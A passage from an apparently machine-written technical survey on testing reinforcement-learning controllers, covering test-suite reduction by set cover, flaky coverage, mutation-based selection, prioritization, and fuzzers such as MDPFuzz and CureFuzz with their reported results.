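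Arab and colleagues build the set greedily. They start with tests at the interval edges, then add a *covering array*, a compact table of tests that contains every required combination. Next they pick tests for each malfunction, preferring those that also fall into empty cells. They then add random tests, favouring conditions that are common on the road, until all four constraints hold and the estimates are precise enough. They give no bound on how much larger the set can be than the smallest possible one. They also don't remove redundant tests at the end, so an early boundary test can stay in the set after later tests make it unnecessary, as T3 did.

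Their case study sweeps grids of speed, time to collision and friction in 1,880 simulated runs, but doesn't compute a minimum set. In the simulation, a truck blocks a T-junction, and a path planner that searches random manoeuvres is tested instead of a learned controller. The finest grid has one run in each of its 1,165 cells. At 185 tests per cell, it would have needed 215,525 runs, which would take about two years on one machine at five minutes per run. The size of such a set depends much more on the required precision than on coverage.

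### Learning the footprint by running the test

In k-projection coverage, the tester chooses the conditions, so a test's footprint is known before it runs. The abstract transitions of a learned controller depend on what it does, so the tester discovers them only by running it. Filling in the table for a pool of 1,000 tests therefore takes 1,000 runs, and the tester has already seen which tests failed before the solver can pick the best 50.

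Minimisation therefore saves time and money only if the tester runs the suite again. Repeating 50 tests at five minutes each takes just over four hours, instead of several days for the full suite. But testers usually repeat tests because something has changed, often the controller itself, and then the coverage recorded for each test may be wrong. Minimising is most clearly worthwhile when the controller stays the same and each new run is expensive, for example when a team repeats a few simulated tests on a track with a real car. Even then, the car may not follow the simulated path.

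### Random footprints

Running the same test case twice may give different episodes. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between repeated tests with the same initial conditions and events. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially *flaky*, meaning that their results can change from run to run. The system under test can also cause this variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes an industrial lift dispatcher whose search algorithm makes random choices, so it may assign the same passengers to different lifts even though the simulator is deterministic.

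A flaky test's coverage may change from run to run. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) reports that flaky tests in ordinary software often cover different code when they pass and when they fail.

A mark in the table then has to become a probability. If one run of a test exercises a requirement with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ independent runs exercise it at least once is

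$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose T2 takes transition 8, from C to E, in 60% of its runs. One run covers it with probability 60%, two with 84%, three with 93.6% and four with 97.4%. For a transition with $q = 0.1$, the tester needs 29 runs to reach 95%.

The integer program needs surprisingly little change. Let $n_\tau$ be the number of times the tester runs test $\tau$, and $q_{\tau r}$ the probability that one run exercises requirement $r$. The chance of missing $r$ in every run is the product of the factors $(1 - q_{\tau r})^{n_\tau}$. To keep it at or below $\delta$, take logarithms:

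$$\sum_{\tau \in P} n_\tau \ln \frac{1}{1 - q_{\tau r}} \ \ge\ \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

This is linear in $n_\tau$, so the same solvers can handle it as long as every $q_{\tau r}$ is below 1. The guarantee applies to each requirement separately. With eight transitions and $\delta = 0.05$, average coverage is at least 95%, but the probability of covering all eight could be as low as 60%.

Randomness also makes overlap useful. T3 was redundant because T2 also takes transition 5. But if each takes it in only 70% of runs, T2 alone covers it with probability 70%, and the two together with probability 91%. In the suite of T1 and T2, only one test covers each transition. A tester who wants backups can count each requirement once for each test that covers it, up to $\ell$ times. *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (2019) studies this as *multi-coverage*. But with $\ell = 2$, T1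 and T2 score 8, while T1 and T3 score 9 despite never taking transition 8. The tester should therefore first make sure the suite covers every requirement at least once, and then count backups.

The formula for $n$ runs also assumes that the runs are independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes between tests whose outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and tests whose outcomes depend on leftover state, and recommends starting the second kind from exactly the same state each time. If a simulator keeps some traffic from the previous run, the formula may be wrong. If every run uses the same random seed and the simulator is otherwise deterministic, the runs are identical and repeating them adds no coverage.

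Testers can also remove the randomness. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* fixes the seed and has every policy take its most likely action instead of drawing one at random. This makes footprints stable, but if the deployed policy still draws at random, the tested policy is not quite the same one. A fixed seed also doesn't remove variation from the timing of parallel processes in a game engine.

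### Choosing the next test after each result

Instead of planning four runs of T2, the tester could repeat it only until the car takes transition 8. With $q = 0.6$, this takes 1.67 runs on average. *Adaptive Greedy Algorithms for Stochastic Set Cover Problems* (Parthasarathy, 2018) analyses this kind of selection for tests whose footprints are random and become known once they run. Adaptive greedy picks the test with the highest expected number of new requirements, observes what it actually covered, and picks again. If every requirement is certain to be covered once all the tests have run, adaptive greedy needs on average at most $H_n$ times as many runs as the best adaptive strategy, which matches the classical guarantee for greedy selection with fixed footprints.

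A team with 100 machines would leave most of them idle if it waited for each result before choosing the next test. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021) bounds how many more tests are needed when they are chosen in batches and their footprints are independent. With $d$ requirements and $r$ batches, the number of tests is at most on the order of $d^{1/r} \log d$ times the number needed when choosing one at a time. For 1,000 requirements, $d^{1/r}$ falls from 1,000 with one batch to about 32 with two and 10 with three. These are worst-case bounds with unknown constants, but they suggest that a few batches give much of the benefit of choosing tests one at a time.

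All of these algorithms assume that the distribution of each footprint is known. A tester with one recorded run of T2 can barely tell whether $q$ for transition 8 is 0.6 or 0.95. Estimating $q$ requires repeated runs, and these may outnumber the runs that the smaller suite saves.

### Footprints after retraining

Retraining can change footprints even if the simulator is perfectly repeatable. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) studied DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, on Atari video games. After a single update of the network, the action with the highest estimated value changed in about 10% of all states. If these changes were spread evenly and independently, an episode of 20 steps would have an 88% chance of including at least one. Many of these changes won't affect the footprint, since a slightly different action often leads to the same cell. But these figures are for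 one update, and retraining typically involves many.

Suppose the retrained car brakes earlier in T2 and produces the episode D C E C E, while T1 and T3 stay the same. T2 now takes only transitions 3, 7 and 8. The suite of T1 and T2, which was minimum for the old policy, now covers six of the eight transitions and misses D→F and F→E. The removal pass discarded T3, which still takes both and would restore full coverage.

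*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* gives some evidence on how well tests carry over from one policy to another, although it measures failures instead of footprints. Tests that made one policy lose within ten steps also defeated, on average, about 25% of 20 similarly strong policies in the game Breakout and about 88% in Space Invaders. The Space Invaders figure probably overstates how well the tests transfer, because some of them may be impossible to pass and would therefore defeat every policy. In two related experiments on that game, only 38% and 49% of the tests selected with a single policy had a confirmed pass by any policy.

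To help keep coverage when the policy changes, a tester can choose the suite for several policies at once. The tester lists each pair of a policy and a transition as a separate requirement and solves the same set-cover problem. With 15 policies and 1,000 transitions each, the factor $\ln n$ rises only from 6.9 to 9.6. The main burden is simulation, because each candidate test now needs 15 runs. The suite still isn't guaranteed to cover the transitions of a sixteenth policy. An option that takes less simulation is to keep the whole pool on disk, rerun the small suite after each retraining, and go back to the discarded tests when coverage drops.

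### Fewer tests or fewer steps

The set-cover program counts every test equally, whatever its length. To minimise total simulation time, the tester sets $c_\tau$ to the simulation time of each test $\tau$ and minimises $\sum c_\tau x_\tau$. The greedy algorithm then picks, at each step, the test that covers the most new requirements per unit of simulation time, and it keeps its $H_n$ guarantee.

Counting tests and counting steps can rank suites in opposite order. Suppose a longer test case produces the episode A B D C A B D F E C E C. It covers all eight transitions in 11 steps, while T1 and T2 together cover them in 8. The long test is better by number of tests, and the pair is better by number of steps. If starting a run takes as long as $s$ steps, the long test takes the time of $s + 11$ steps and the pair takes $2s + 8$, so the long test is faster only when $s$ exceeds 3. Ghasemi, Asgari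 Araghi and colleagues (2026) rightly claim a smaller suite and shorter tests as two separate gains for *MoTDeReL*, a method that uses reinforcement learning to generate tests for ordinary software.

Long tests are also less reliable when the environment is random. The car takes transition 8 at the fourth step of T2 but at the tenth step of the long test. If each step has a 95% chance of going as recorded, and any deviation ruins the rest of the episode, T2 reaches transition 8 in 81% of runs and the long test in 60%. To have at least a 95% chance of covering transition 8, the tester would need two runs of T2 or four of the long test.

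## What is lost when a suite is reduced

The set-cover program treats two tests with the same footprint as interchangeable. It keeps one and drops the other, regardless of what else happened in the two episodes. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 tests that all take the same four transitions as T2. In 998 of them the car stays safe, and in the other two it hits the vehicle in front on its second visit to E. Each of the 1,000 tests gives full coverage when combined with T1. If the tester keeps one of them at random, the chance of keeping a failing test is 0.2%.

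Reduction is even more likely to remove failures that end an episode early. The car that starts in D and enters F with a gap of six metres, closing at nine metres per second, crashes there, so its only transition is D→F. T2 covers D→F and three other transitions, so a solver that drops every test whose footprint lies inside another's will always discard the crash. The tester can prevent this by adding the collision to the list as a separate abstract state, since no safe test can cover the transition from F to a collision.

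The tester already knows about these two failures from running the whole pool. The greater loss comes later, when the tester reruns only the small suite on a retrained controller. Two tests that passed before may now fail, and the old footprints can't be used to predict which two. Researchers have measured this kind of loss on conventional software by running full and reduced suites on programs with known faults and comparing how many faults each detects.

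### Reduction experiments on ordinary software

*Test-Suite Reduction for Model Based Tests* (Heimdahl and George) describes two earlier experiments with opposite results. In one of them, *Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness* (1995), Wong, Horgan and colleagues seeded faults by hand in UNIX utilities, one fault per copy. They generated many random test sets and reduced each to a minimal subset with the same code coverage. The subsets detected almost as many faults as the full sets. The journal version, Wong (1998), concludes that a test set's coverage matters more than its size.

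Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (1998), in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Minimization on the Fault Detection*, ran a similar experiment on seven sets of C programs with seeded faults. Their full suites covered every branch and contained redundant tests. This time, reduction seriously weakened fault detection. Heimdahl and George report that the loss ranged from 0% to 100% of the faults in this experiment and a later one by Jones and Harrold.

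Heimdahl and George found these results hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that the faults differed in how many tests could detect them. If half the tests in a pool of 1,000 detect a fault, ten tests drawn at random will miss it less than 0.1% of the time. If only two detect it, ten random tests will miss it 98% of the time. An experiment whose faults were mostly easy to detect would therefore show little loss in fault detection. The experiments also used different coverage criteria, so this may not be the whole explanation.

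Heimdahl and George then ran their own experiment on a model of a flight guidance system, which selects the active modes of an aircraft's automatic guidance. They made 100 copies of the model, each with one fault of a kind that engineers had introduced while developing it. For each of six coverage criteria, a program generated one test per requirement. They then went through these tests in random order and kept only those that raised the coverage, repeating this five times per criterion. The table gives the averages.

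| Criterion | Tests, full suite | Tests, reduced | Faults found, full suite | Faults found, reduced | Faults lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of variables | 115 | 20.2 | 32 | 27.0 | 15.6% |
| Transitions | 313 | 37.6 | 64 | 58.0 | 9.4% |
| Decisions | 435 | 44.0 | 67 | 61.6 | 8.1% |
| Decisions, in use | 478 | 41.6 | 69 | 62.6 | 9.3% |
| MC/DC | 537 | 32.4 | 70 | 63.2 | 9.7% |
| MC/DC, in use | 334 | 31.6 | 72 | 66.8 | 7.2% |

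A decision is a true-or-false expression in the model, and decision coverage requires each one to be true at least once and false at least once. MC/DC also requires evidence that each condition inside a decision can change the decision's outcome. "In use" means that the model must evaluate the decision during the test.

The reduced suites were 82% to 94% smaller than the full suites and found 7% to 16% fewer faults. Heimdahl and George consider any such loss unacceptable in critical systems, although the trade-off would be good for many other purposes. They also ran 100 random tests, which found 66 faults. The reduced suites found fewer on average under every criterion except the strictest, but the random suite was more than twice as large.

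### Coverage or just more tests?

These experiments hold coverage constant and vary suite size. To learn whether higher coverage improves fault detection, one has to compare suites of the same size. Suppose instead that the sizes differ, and that every test has a 1% chance of detecting a certain fault, whatever it covers. Three tests then detect the fault with probability 3%, and 100 tests with probability 63%. The larger suite will usually also have higher coverage, so coverage and detection will rise together even though coverage has no effect on detection.

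Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, therefore compared suites of equal size. They took five large Java programs and drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests, 1,000 for each program and size. They scored each suite's fault detection by the share of *mutants* it detected. Mutants are copies of a program with one small change, such as a negated condition. When they ignored size, the correlation between coverage and this score was moderate to high, but among suites of the same size it was only low to moderate. Stricter coverage criteria were no more informative, whereas in the flight guidance experiment the suites built to meet the strictest criterion found the most faults and lost the smallest share of them when reduced.

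*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a post on the software research blog It Will Never Work in Theory, took the result to mean that the number of tests has most of the predictive value. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues reject that reading in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). Developers write tests to exercise something, and the size of the suite follows from that, rather than from choosing a number of tests and drawing them at random. Size and coverage are also so closely linked that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection.

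Their third objection is mathematical. For a single fault, detection is a yes-or-no outcome, and its correlation with a continuous quantity such as coverage can't reach 1. If coverage is normally distributed across suites and a share $p$ of them detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. This gives 0.80 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.58 for $p = 0.1$. For $p = 0.002$, the chance of keeping a failing test in the pool of 1,000, it gives 0.14. A researcher who correlated coverage with the detection of such a rare failure would find a weak relationship even if coverage predicted it as well as it possibly could.

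This limit applies to studies that follow one fault at a time, such as the 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues that Chen and colleagues re-examine. It doesn't explain the result of Inozemtseva and Holmes, because they correlated coverage with the share of mutants detected, which is not a yes-or-no outcome.

Chen and colleagues propose a more practical comparison. They built each suite as a tester would, by adding tests that raise coverage, and compared it at each step with a random suite of the same size. They did this 100 times for each of 231 real faults in Java programs. Suites built for coverage detected more faults on average than random ones. Until coverage was complete, they also did at least as well as suites built to detect mutants. But when a suite that detected the fault was reduced to a smaller one with full coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault. Most suites reduced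 so as to keep detecting every mutant still detected the fault, but they were larger.

Coverage is therefore useful for deciding which test to add next, but reaching full coverage is a poor reason to delete the remaining tests. About 30% of these faults had only one test that could detect them in their test pools, which also included automatically generated tests. A reduced suite misses such a fault unless the tester happens to keep that test.

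### From programs to controllers

None of these experiments used a learned controller, so a tester shouldn't expect to lose 7% to 16% of a controller's failures. The counting argument does carry over, because it depends only on how many of the interchangeable tests fail. Chen and colleagues have a measure for this called *probabilistic coupling*. For a fault $f$ and a test requirement $r$, it is

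$$\mathrm{pc}(r,f) = \Pr(\text{a test detects } f \mid \text{the test exercises } r)$$

If the coupling is 1 for some requirement, reduction can't lose the fault, because every suite that covers the requirement detects it. Suppose 1,000 tests take the transition D→F and two of them crash in F, so the coupling is 0.2%. Now split F at a closing speed of 6.5 metres per second, as in the section on abstraction, and suppose ten of the tests enter the severe half, F2, including both that crash. The coupling of D→F2 with the crash is 20%. A reduction method that picks one test at random from those that cover the transition now has a one in five chance of keeping a crash, instead of one in 500.

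Losses are probably larger with controllers than with programs. A wrong variable in a line of code may affect many of the runs that execute the line, but a cell covers a continuous range of gaps and speeds, and the controller may fail in only a small part of it. The flight guidance model has no numeric variables, and Heimdahl and George warn against applying their results to systems that have them.

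On the other hand, neural networks often act similarly in similar states. If the car brakes too weakly at nine metres per second, it probably does so at 8.9 as well, and many tests in that region will fail, so the reduced suite is more likely to keep at least one of them.

The loss is also harder to define for a learned controller than for a program. In a program, ten failing tests may all come from one faulty line, and a researcher counts them as one fault. A controller has no faulty line, so the tester has to decide whether ten crashes in F are ten failures or one. If a reduced suite keeps only one of the ten crashes, it has lost 90% of the failures under the first count and none under the second.

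### Known failures and repeated visits

The simplest safeguard is to keep every test that has failed, by setting $x_\tau = 1$ for each one in the integer program. With the pool of 1,000, the suite grows from two tests to four, or to three if one of the failing tests takes T2's place. How much the suite grows depends on how often the controller fails. In the Cart-Pole experiment of Zolfagharian and colleagues, an average of 1,789 of 5,441 random episodes failed, so the reduced suite would have about 1,789 tests. The tester could group similar failures and keep one from each group, but this treats the failures in a group as interchangeable.

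Rerunning old failures shows whether retraining has fixed a known problem. Old failures are less useful for finding new problems, since a test that makes one policy fail often doesn't make another fail, as the Breakout results showed.

Another safeguard is to keep several tests for each footprint or cell. If $K$ of $N$ tests with the same footprint fail and the tester keeps $n$ at random, the chance of keeping at least one failure is

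$$1 - \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

For $N = 1{,}000$, this gives:

| Tests kept | 2 of 1,000 fail | 10 of 1,000 fail | 50 of 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 19% | 65% | 99.6% |
| 500 | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Keeping ten tests per footprint helps with fairly common failures but hardly at all with the two rare ones. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one of those two, the tester would have to keep 777 of the 1,000 tests, which reduces the suite by only 22%.

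Choosing the extra tests deliberately works better if the tester knows which quantities matter. Among the tests that enter F, the tester could keep the one with the smallest gap and the one with the highest closing speed. Either rule might pick the crashing test straight away, but they wouldn't help find a failure caused by something the tester didn't think of, such as a wet road.

Chen and colleagues tested a version of repeated coverage on their Java faults. Whenever a suite reached full coverage, they kept it and started building another for the same requirements. They compared this with switching to mutants as the new requirements once coverage was complete. Switching gave the highest probability of detecting the fault overall.

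### Keeping the tests that detect seeded faults

A tester can add a row to the coverage table for each mutant of the controller. A test gets a mark in that row if the original controller passes it and the mutant fails it. The reduced suite must then cover every transition and detect every mutant that the full pool detects.

In the car example, this separates tests with equal footprints. The controller never brakes harder than 5 m/s², and the mutant never brakes harder than 4 m/s². In T2, the car enters F 9 m behind the vehicle in front, closing at 4 m/s, and needs less than 1 m/s² to avoid a collision, so both versions pass. Another test takes the same transitions but enters F with a gap of 6 m, closing at 7 m/s. It requires about 4.1 m/s², so the original passes if it brakes hard at once, and the mutant crashes. The reduced suite must include this test or another that detects the mutant.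 If retraining later makes the controller brake more weakly, the suite has a good chance of revealing it.

Other mutants could come from small changes to the network's weights or from retraining it with a damaged reward function. Their quality matters more than their number. A change that makes the car swerve off every road fails every test, so it doesn't help choose between them, and neither does a change that no test detects. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that if the developers' full suite missed a mutant, the mutant behaved like the original program. These made up 0.4% to 35% of the mutants, depending on the program. In a controller, such a mutant could instead contain a rare failure that the pool is too small to find.

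The main drawback is simulation time. Running 1,000 tests on 20 mutants takes 20,000 runs, or 69 days on one machine at five minutes each, compared with three and a half days to run the original pool once. Mutants that need new training take longer. If the simulator is random, a mutant may fail a test by chance, so the tester has to repeat runs to be sure the change caused the failure. If the environment is repeatable, the tester can save time by skipping any test that never enters a state where the mutant acts differently from the original controller.

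The evidence that a suite reduced using mutants still detects faults comes from Java programs with real bugs. For controllers, the result depends on whether the seeded faults resemble the mistakes that training produces.

### Ordering the tests instead of deleting them

Heimdahl and George suggest, but did not test, *test-case prioritization* as an alternative to reduction. The tester keeps the whole pool, sorts it by how likely each test is to reveal a fault, and runs as many as time allows. According to *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Birchler and colleagues have done something similar for self-driving software, using genetic algorithms to favour simulations quick to run and different from one another.

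Coverage can provide the order in which to run the tests. The greedy rule would run T3, T1 and T2 and then start again on the remaining tests. If 1,000 tests share T2's footprint, coverage can't distinguish between them, so their order after the first one is random. Reaching the first of the two failing tests takes 334 runs on average, or about 28 hours at five minutes each. A fixed suite with a single passing test from that group would never find the failure, however often the tester repeated it on the same repeatable controller.

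If the tester always runs the same 50 of 1,000 tests, the other 950 are never used. Rotating the tests avoids this. Each night, the tester runs a small suite with full coverage but picks a different test from each group with the same footprint. This takes no more simulation time per night than a fixed suite. But a change in the results may come from a different test instead of a different controller, so the tester also needs to run any newly failing test on the previous version of the controller.

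### Testing the states where the decision matters

*Test Where Decisions Matter* chooses tests by how much the controller's action in a state can affect safety. Its method needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For each state, it computes an optimistic estimate, the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve, and a pessimistic estimate, the lowest. With $e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a)$ for the optimistic estimate after action $a$ in state $s$, the importance of the state is

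$$\mathrm{rank}(s) = \max_{a,\,a'} \left( e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a) - e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a') \right)$$

Suppose a car in state D can still be certain of avoiding a collision if it brakes, but has at best a 20% chance of avoiding one if it accelerates. The importance of D is the difference, 0.8. If the car can still be certain of avoiding a collision after any action in state A, then A has an importance of zero and testing it can wait.

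The tester checks which action the controller takes in the most important states, deletes all other actions in those states from the model, and recomputes the estimates. The two estimates move closer together as the model comes to resemble the controller. A state is safe once even its pessimistic estimate meets the required probability, and unsafe once even its optimistic estimate falls short. If the controller acts dangerously in one state, the states leading to it become more important and are tested next.

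In a small grid world with 196 states, the method classified 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe after only 33 queries to the controller. When it chose states at random, it had to query almost all of them. On a drone task with 25,517 states, ranking states by importance cut the running time at one wind setting from 1,793 seconds to 270. For the two controllers built for the strongest wind disturbances, the method found 15 and 775 states in which the drone behaved unsafely although it could have stayed safe.

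These counts aren't comparable with the suite sizes in the earlier experiments, because each question to the controller yields one action and doesn't run an episode. The method can skip a state because the model proves that the controller's action there can't make the result unsafe. Coverage can't provide this proof. However, the proof depends on the model's accuracy, and a tester with a driving simulator and twenty continuous variables has no table of probabilities to start from.

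Testing every important state took too long on a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, so only 20% of the states in each cluster of similar states were tested. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. But sampling brings back the problem of treating tests as interchangeable. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe and the tester picks five at random, the chance of missing it is 80%.

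### Selecting tests with several policies

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* selects tests that are likely to remain useful when the controller changes. Its method, *multi-policy test case selection* (MPTCS), runs $m$ policies on each candidate test. A test's difficulty is the share of policies that fail it, or zero if they all fail it.

Keeping only the most difficult tests could fill the suite with near-copies. MPTCS therefore places each test on a two-dimensional grid and keeps the most difficult one in each cell. One axis measures how much the states visited by the policies differ, and the other measures how confident the policies are in their first action. Unlike the transition criteria, this grid describes how a group of policies responds to a test.

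MPTCS was tested on small versions of four Atari games, where a policy failed if it lost within ten steps. MDPFuzz first generated at least 20,000 failures of one strong policy per game. MPTCS then selected tests using 15 policies, and these tests were run on 20 others. In Seaquest, the selected tests defeated 61% of the other policies on average, compared with 50% for tests selected with a single policy. The gains in the other three games were about 5, 17 and 6 percentage points.

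The grid also made the suite more varied in most games. In Space Invaders, the tests led to about 31 different observations each, compared with 2.3 for a suite of the 2,500 most difficult tests. In Breakout, the grid gave slightly less variety. These experiments are closer to reducing a controller's suite than the ones on ordinary software, but they measure how difficult and varied the selected tests are, not how many of one controller's failures are lost with the discarded tests.

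The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of policies. Running 20,000 candidates on 15 policies takes 300,000 runs. That is manageable for ten-step games, but at five minutes per run it would take almost three years on one machine. Adding policies also helps less and less, because a test's highest possible score with $m$ policies is $(m-1)/m$. This maximum rises from 0.5 with two policies to 0.8 with five and 0.93 with 15.

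MPTCS favours weaknesses that many policies share, so it can discard a rare failure specific to one controller. If only one of 15 policies crashes on a test, the test's difficulty is 1/15, and any harder test in the same grid cell will replace it. A test that all 15 policies pass has a difficulty of zero, even if the next version of the controller would fail it. A tester who uses MPTCS to build a reusable suite should therefore store the current controller's failures separately.

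## Generating tests that reach uncovered behaviour

Reduction and prioritization can only use tests the tester already has. If no test in the pool puts the car just behind another vehicle while approaching it at nine metres per second, the tester has to generate one. The simplest method is to draw initial states at random. Most other methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next tests.

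### The fuzzing loop

Coverage-guided fuzzing makes small random changes to earlier tests and keeps the changed tests that do something new. For a controller, the loop has five steps:

1. Choose a test, called a *seed*, from the pool.
2. Change its initial state slightly, for example by adding half a metre per second to the closing speed.
3. Run the controller from the changed state and store the test if the episode fails.
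4. Measure how much the episode differs from earlier ones.
5. Add the changed test to the pool if it is new enough, discard it otherwise, and start again.

A fuzzer can reach a distant failure by saving intermediate tests in the pool and changing them further. T2 enters cell F nine metres behind the vehicle in front, closing at four metres per second. The crash happens when the car enters with a gap of six metres, closing at nine metres per second, which is many small changes away. Suppose one change produces a test that enters F with a gap of seven metres, closing at 7.5 metres per second. The controller still stops in time, but the new test is much closer to the crash. If it takes the same transitions as T2, a fuzzer that counts abstract transitions will discard it and go back to T2. With finer cells, the fuzzer would keep the new test but would also fill the pool with near-copies, so several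 fuzzers for controllers measure novelty on a continuous scale instead.

MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang introduced in 2022, adds two rules to this loop. It chooses seeds in proportion to their *sensitivity*, the absolute change in total reward when the initial state changes slightly. With three seeds of sensitivity 6, 3 and 1, it picks the first seed 60% of the time. It also keeps any changed test that earns less reward than its seed, even if the episode resembles earlier ones. If the car's reward drops as the gap shrinks, this second rule keeps a test with a smaller gap for later tests to build on, without measuring novelty.

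### Density, prediction error and early stopping

To measure novelty, MDPFuzz estimates how likely an episode is, given the episodes it has already learned from. For an episode with states $s_0$ to $s_{M-1}$, the score is

$$d = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Each fraction estimates how likely the next state is after the current one. MDPFuzz treats an episode as new if $d$ is below a threshold $\tau$, which was 0.01 in the main experiments.

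The car-following tests give a simple version with cells instead of continuous states. Two of the three tests start in A and one starts in D. Cars leave D for F two times out of three, and leave C for A or E once each. Every other cell has only one exit. T1 therefore scores $2/3 \times 1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/9$, T2 scores $1/3 \times 2/3 \times 1/2 = 1/9$, and T3 scores $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$, which makes T3 the most familiar. An episode scores zero if it includes a transition that no test has taken.

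Real states are continuous, so MDPFuzz estimates $p$ with two *Gaussian mixtures* (weighted sums of bell-shaped curves), one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Each time MDPFuzz keeps a test, it adjusts the curves to the new episode.

The values of $p$ are now densities, which can exceed 1, and this causes problems in long products. If every fraction in a 300-step episode is 0.9, the product is about $10^{-14}$. If every fraction is 1.1, it is about $10^{12}$. In practice, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most scores were either close to zero or extremely large. The exact threshold therefore hardly matters, but the score also can't usefully rank episodes by how new they are. The original code limits each fraction to 1, so the product can only shrink as an episode gets longer, and long episodes tend to look new whatever happens in them.

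CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, uses two small neural networks with the same structure. The first, the target $T$, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor $P$, learns to reproduce the target's output for every state the fuzzer visits. The novelty of a state $s$ is the squared error

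$$E(s) = \lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2$$

The target's output is arbitrary and only gives the predictor something to learn. The predictor improves only on the kinds of state it sees often, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. CureFuzz averages the error over the episode and chooses seeds by combining this average with an estimate of how likely each seed is to lead to a crash.

Averaging the error over an episode can hide a brief new event. Suppose 299 states have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 1. The average is 0.013, barely above the 0.010 of a familiar episode. MDPFuzz uses a product instead, so one very unlikely step can make the whole episode count as new.

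SeqDivFuzz uses novelty to save simulation time. According to Mazouni and Gotlieb, it trains a model before fuzzing starts, uses it at fixed checkpoints to judge whether the states so far are diverse enough, and stops the episode if they aren't. Stopping halfway saves half the simulation but can miss a failure that would have happened later. In the pool of 1,000 tests with the same footprint as T2, two cars crash on their second visit to E. If their episodes look like the other 998 until then, SeqDivFuzz may stop them before the crash.

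### Fuzzing without the density model

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures than the same fuzzer without the density model. Mazouni and Gotlieb call the version without the model Fuzzer. It still chooses sensitive seeds and keeps tests that earn less reward. To check the result, Mazouni and Gotlieb first reran the original code and found several errors. In a multi-agent navigation task, the pool stored each episode's final state instead of its initial state, so the next test could begin where an earlier one had ended. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. In the only task that came with code for Fuzzer, the code still computed the densities without using them, which slowed Fuzzer down unnecessarily.

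After the corrections, Fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four tasks. In those three, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as MDPFuzz ran in twelve. The density model helped only in CARLA.

A time limit favours the method that computes less. Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore reimplemented both fuzzers from the published algorithm, added three tasks and a random tester, and gave every method 5,000 tests. Fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The time spent computing densities can't explain these differences, because both methods ran the same number of tests. Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried twenty combinations of settings for the mixtures, and none justified using them.

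Both fuzzers still beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so reusing earlier tests was worthwhile. Neither beat it in Lunar Lander, the task with the rarest failures, where the controller fails from only about 0.5% of initial states. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran this controller from four million evenly spaced initial states and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions. This should have helped the fuzzers, since when failures are close together, a small change to a failing test often gives another failure.

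### Six methods with twelve hours each

Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They gave six methods twelve hours on each of three tasks and repeated every run five times. Two of the methods are new here. QDFuzz searches for crashes that differ in behaviour, and G-Model generates initial states with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images.

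The controllers failed in 1.1% of random tests on Mountain Car, 1.6% on BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA. A car that fails to arrive within 200 steps also counts as a "crash", even without a collision. A crash counted only if a second, more robust controller passed the same test, which excludes tests that no controller could pass. The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Method | BipedalWalker: tests | BipedalWalker: crashes | Crashes per 100 tests | CARLA: tests | CARLA: crashes | Crashes per 100 tests |
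|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0 |

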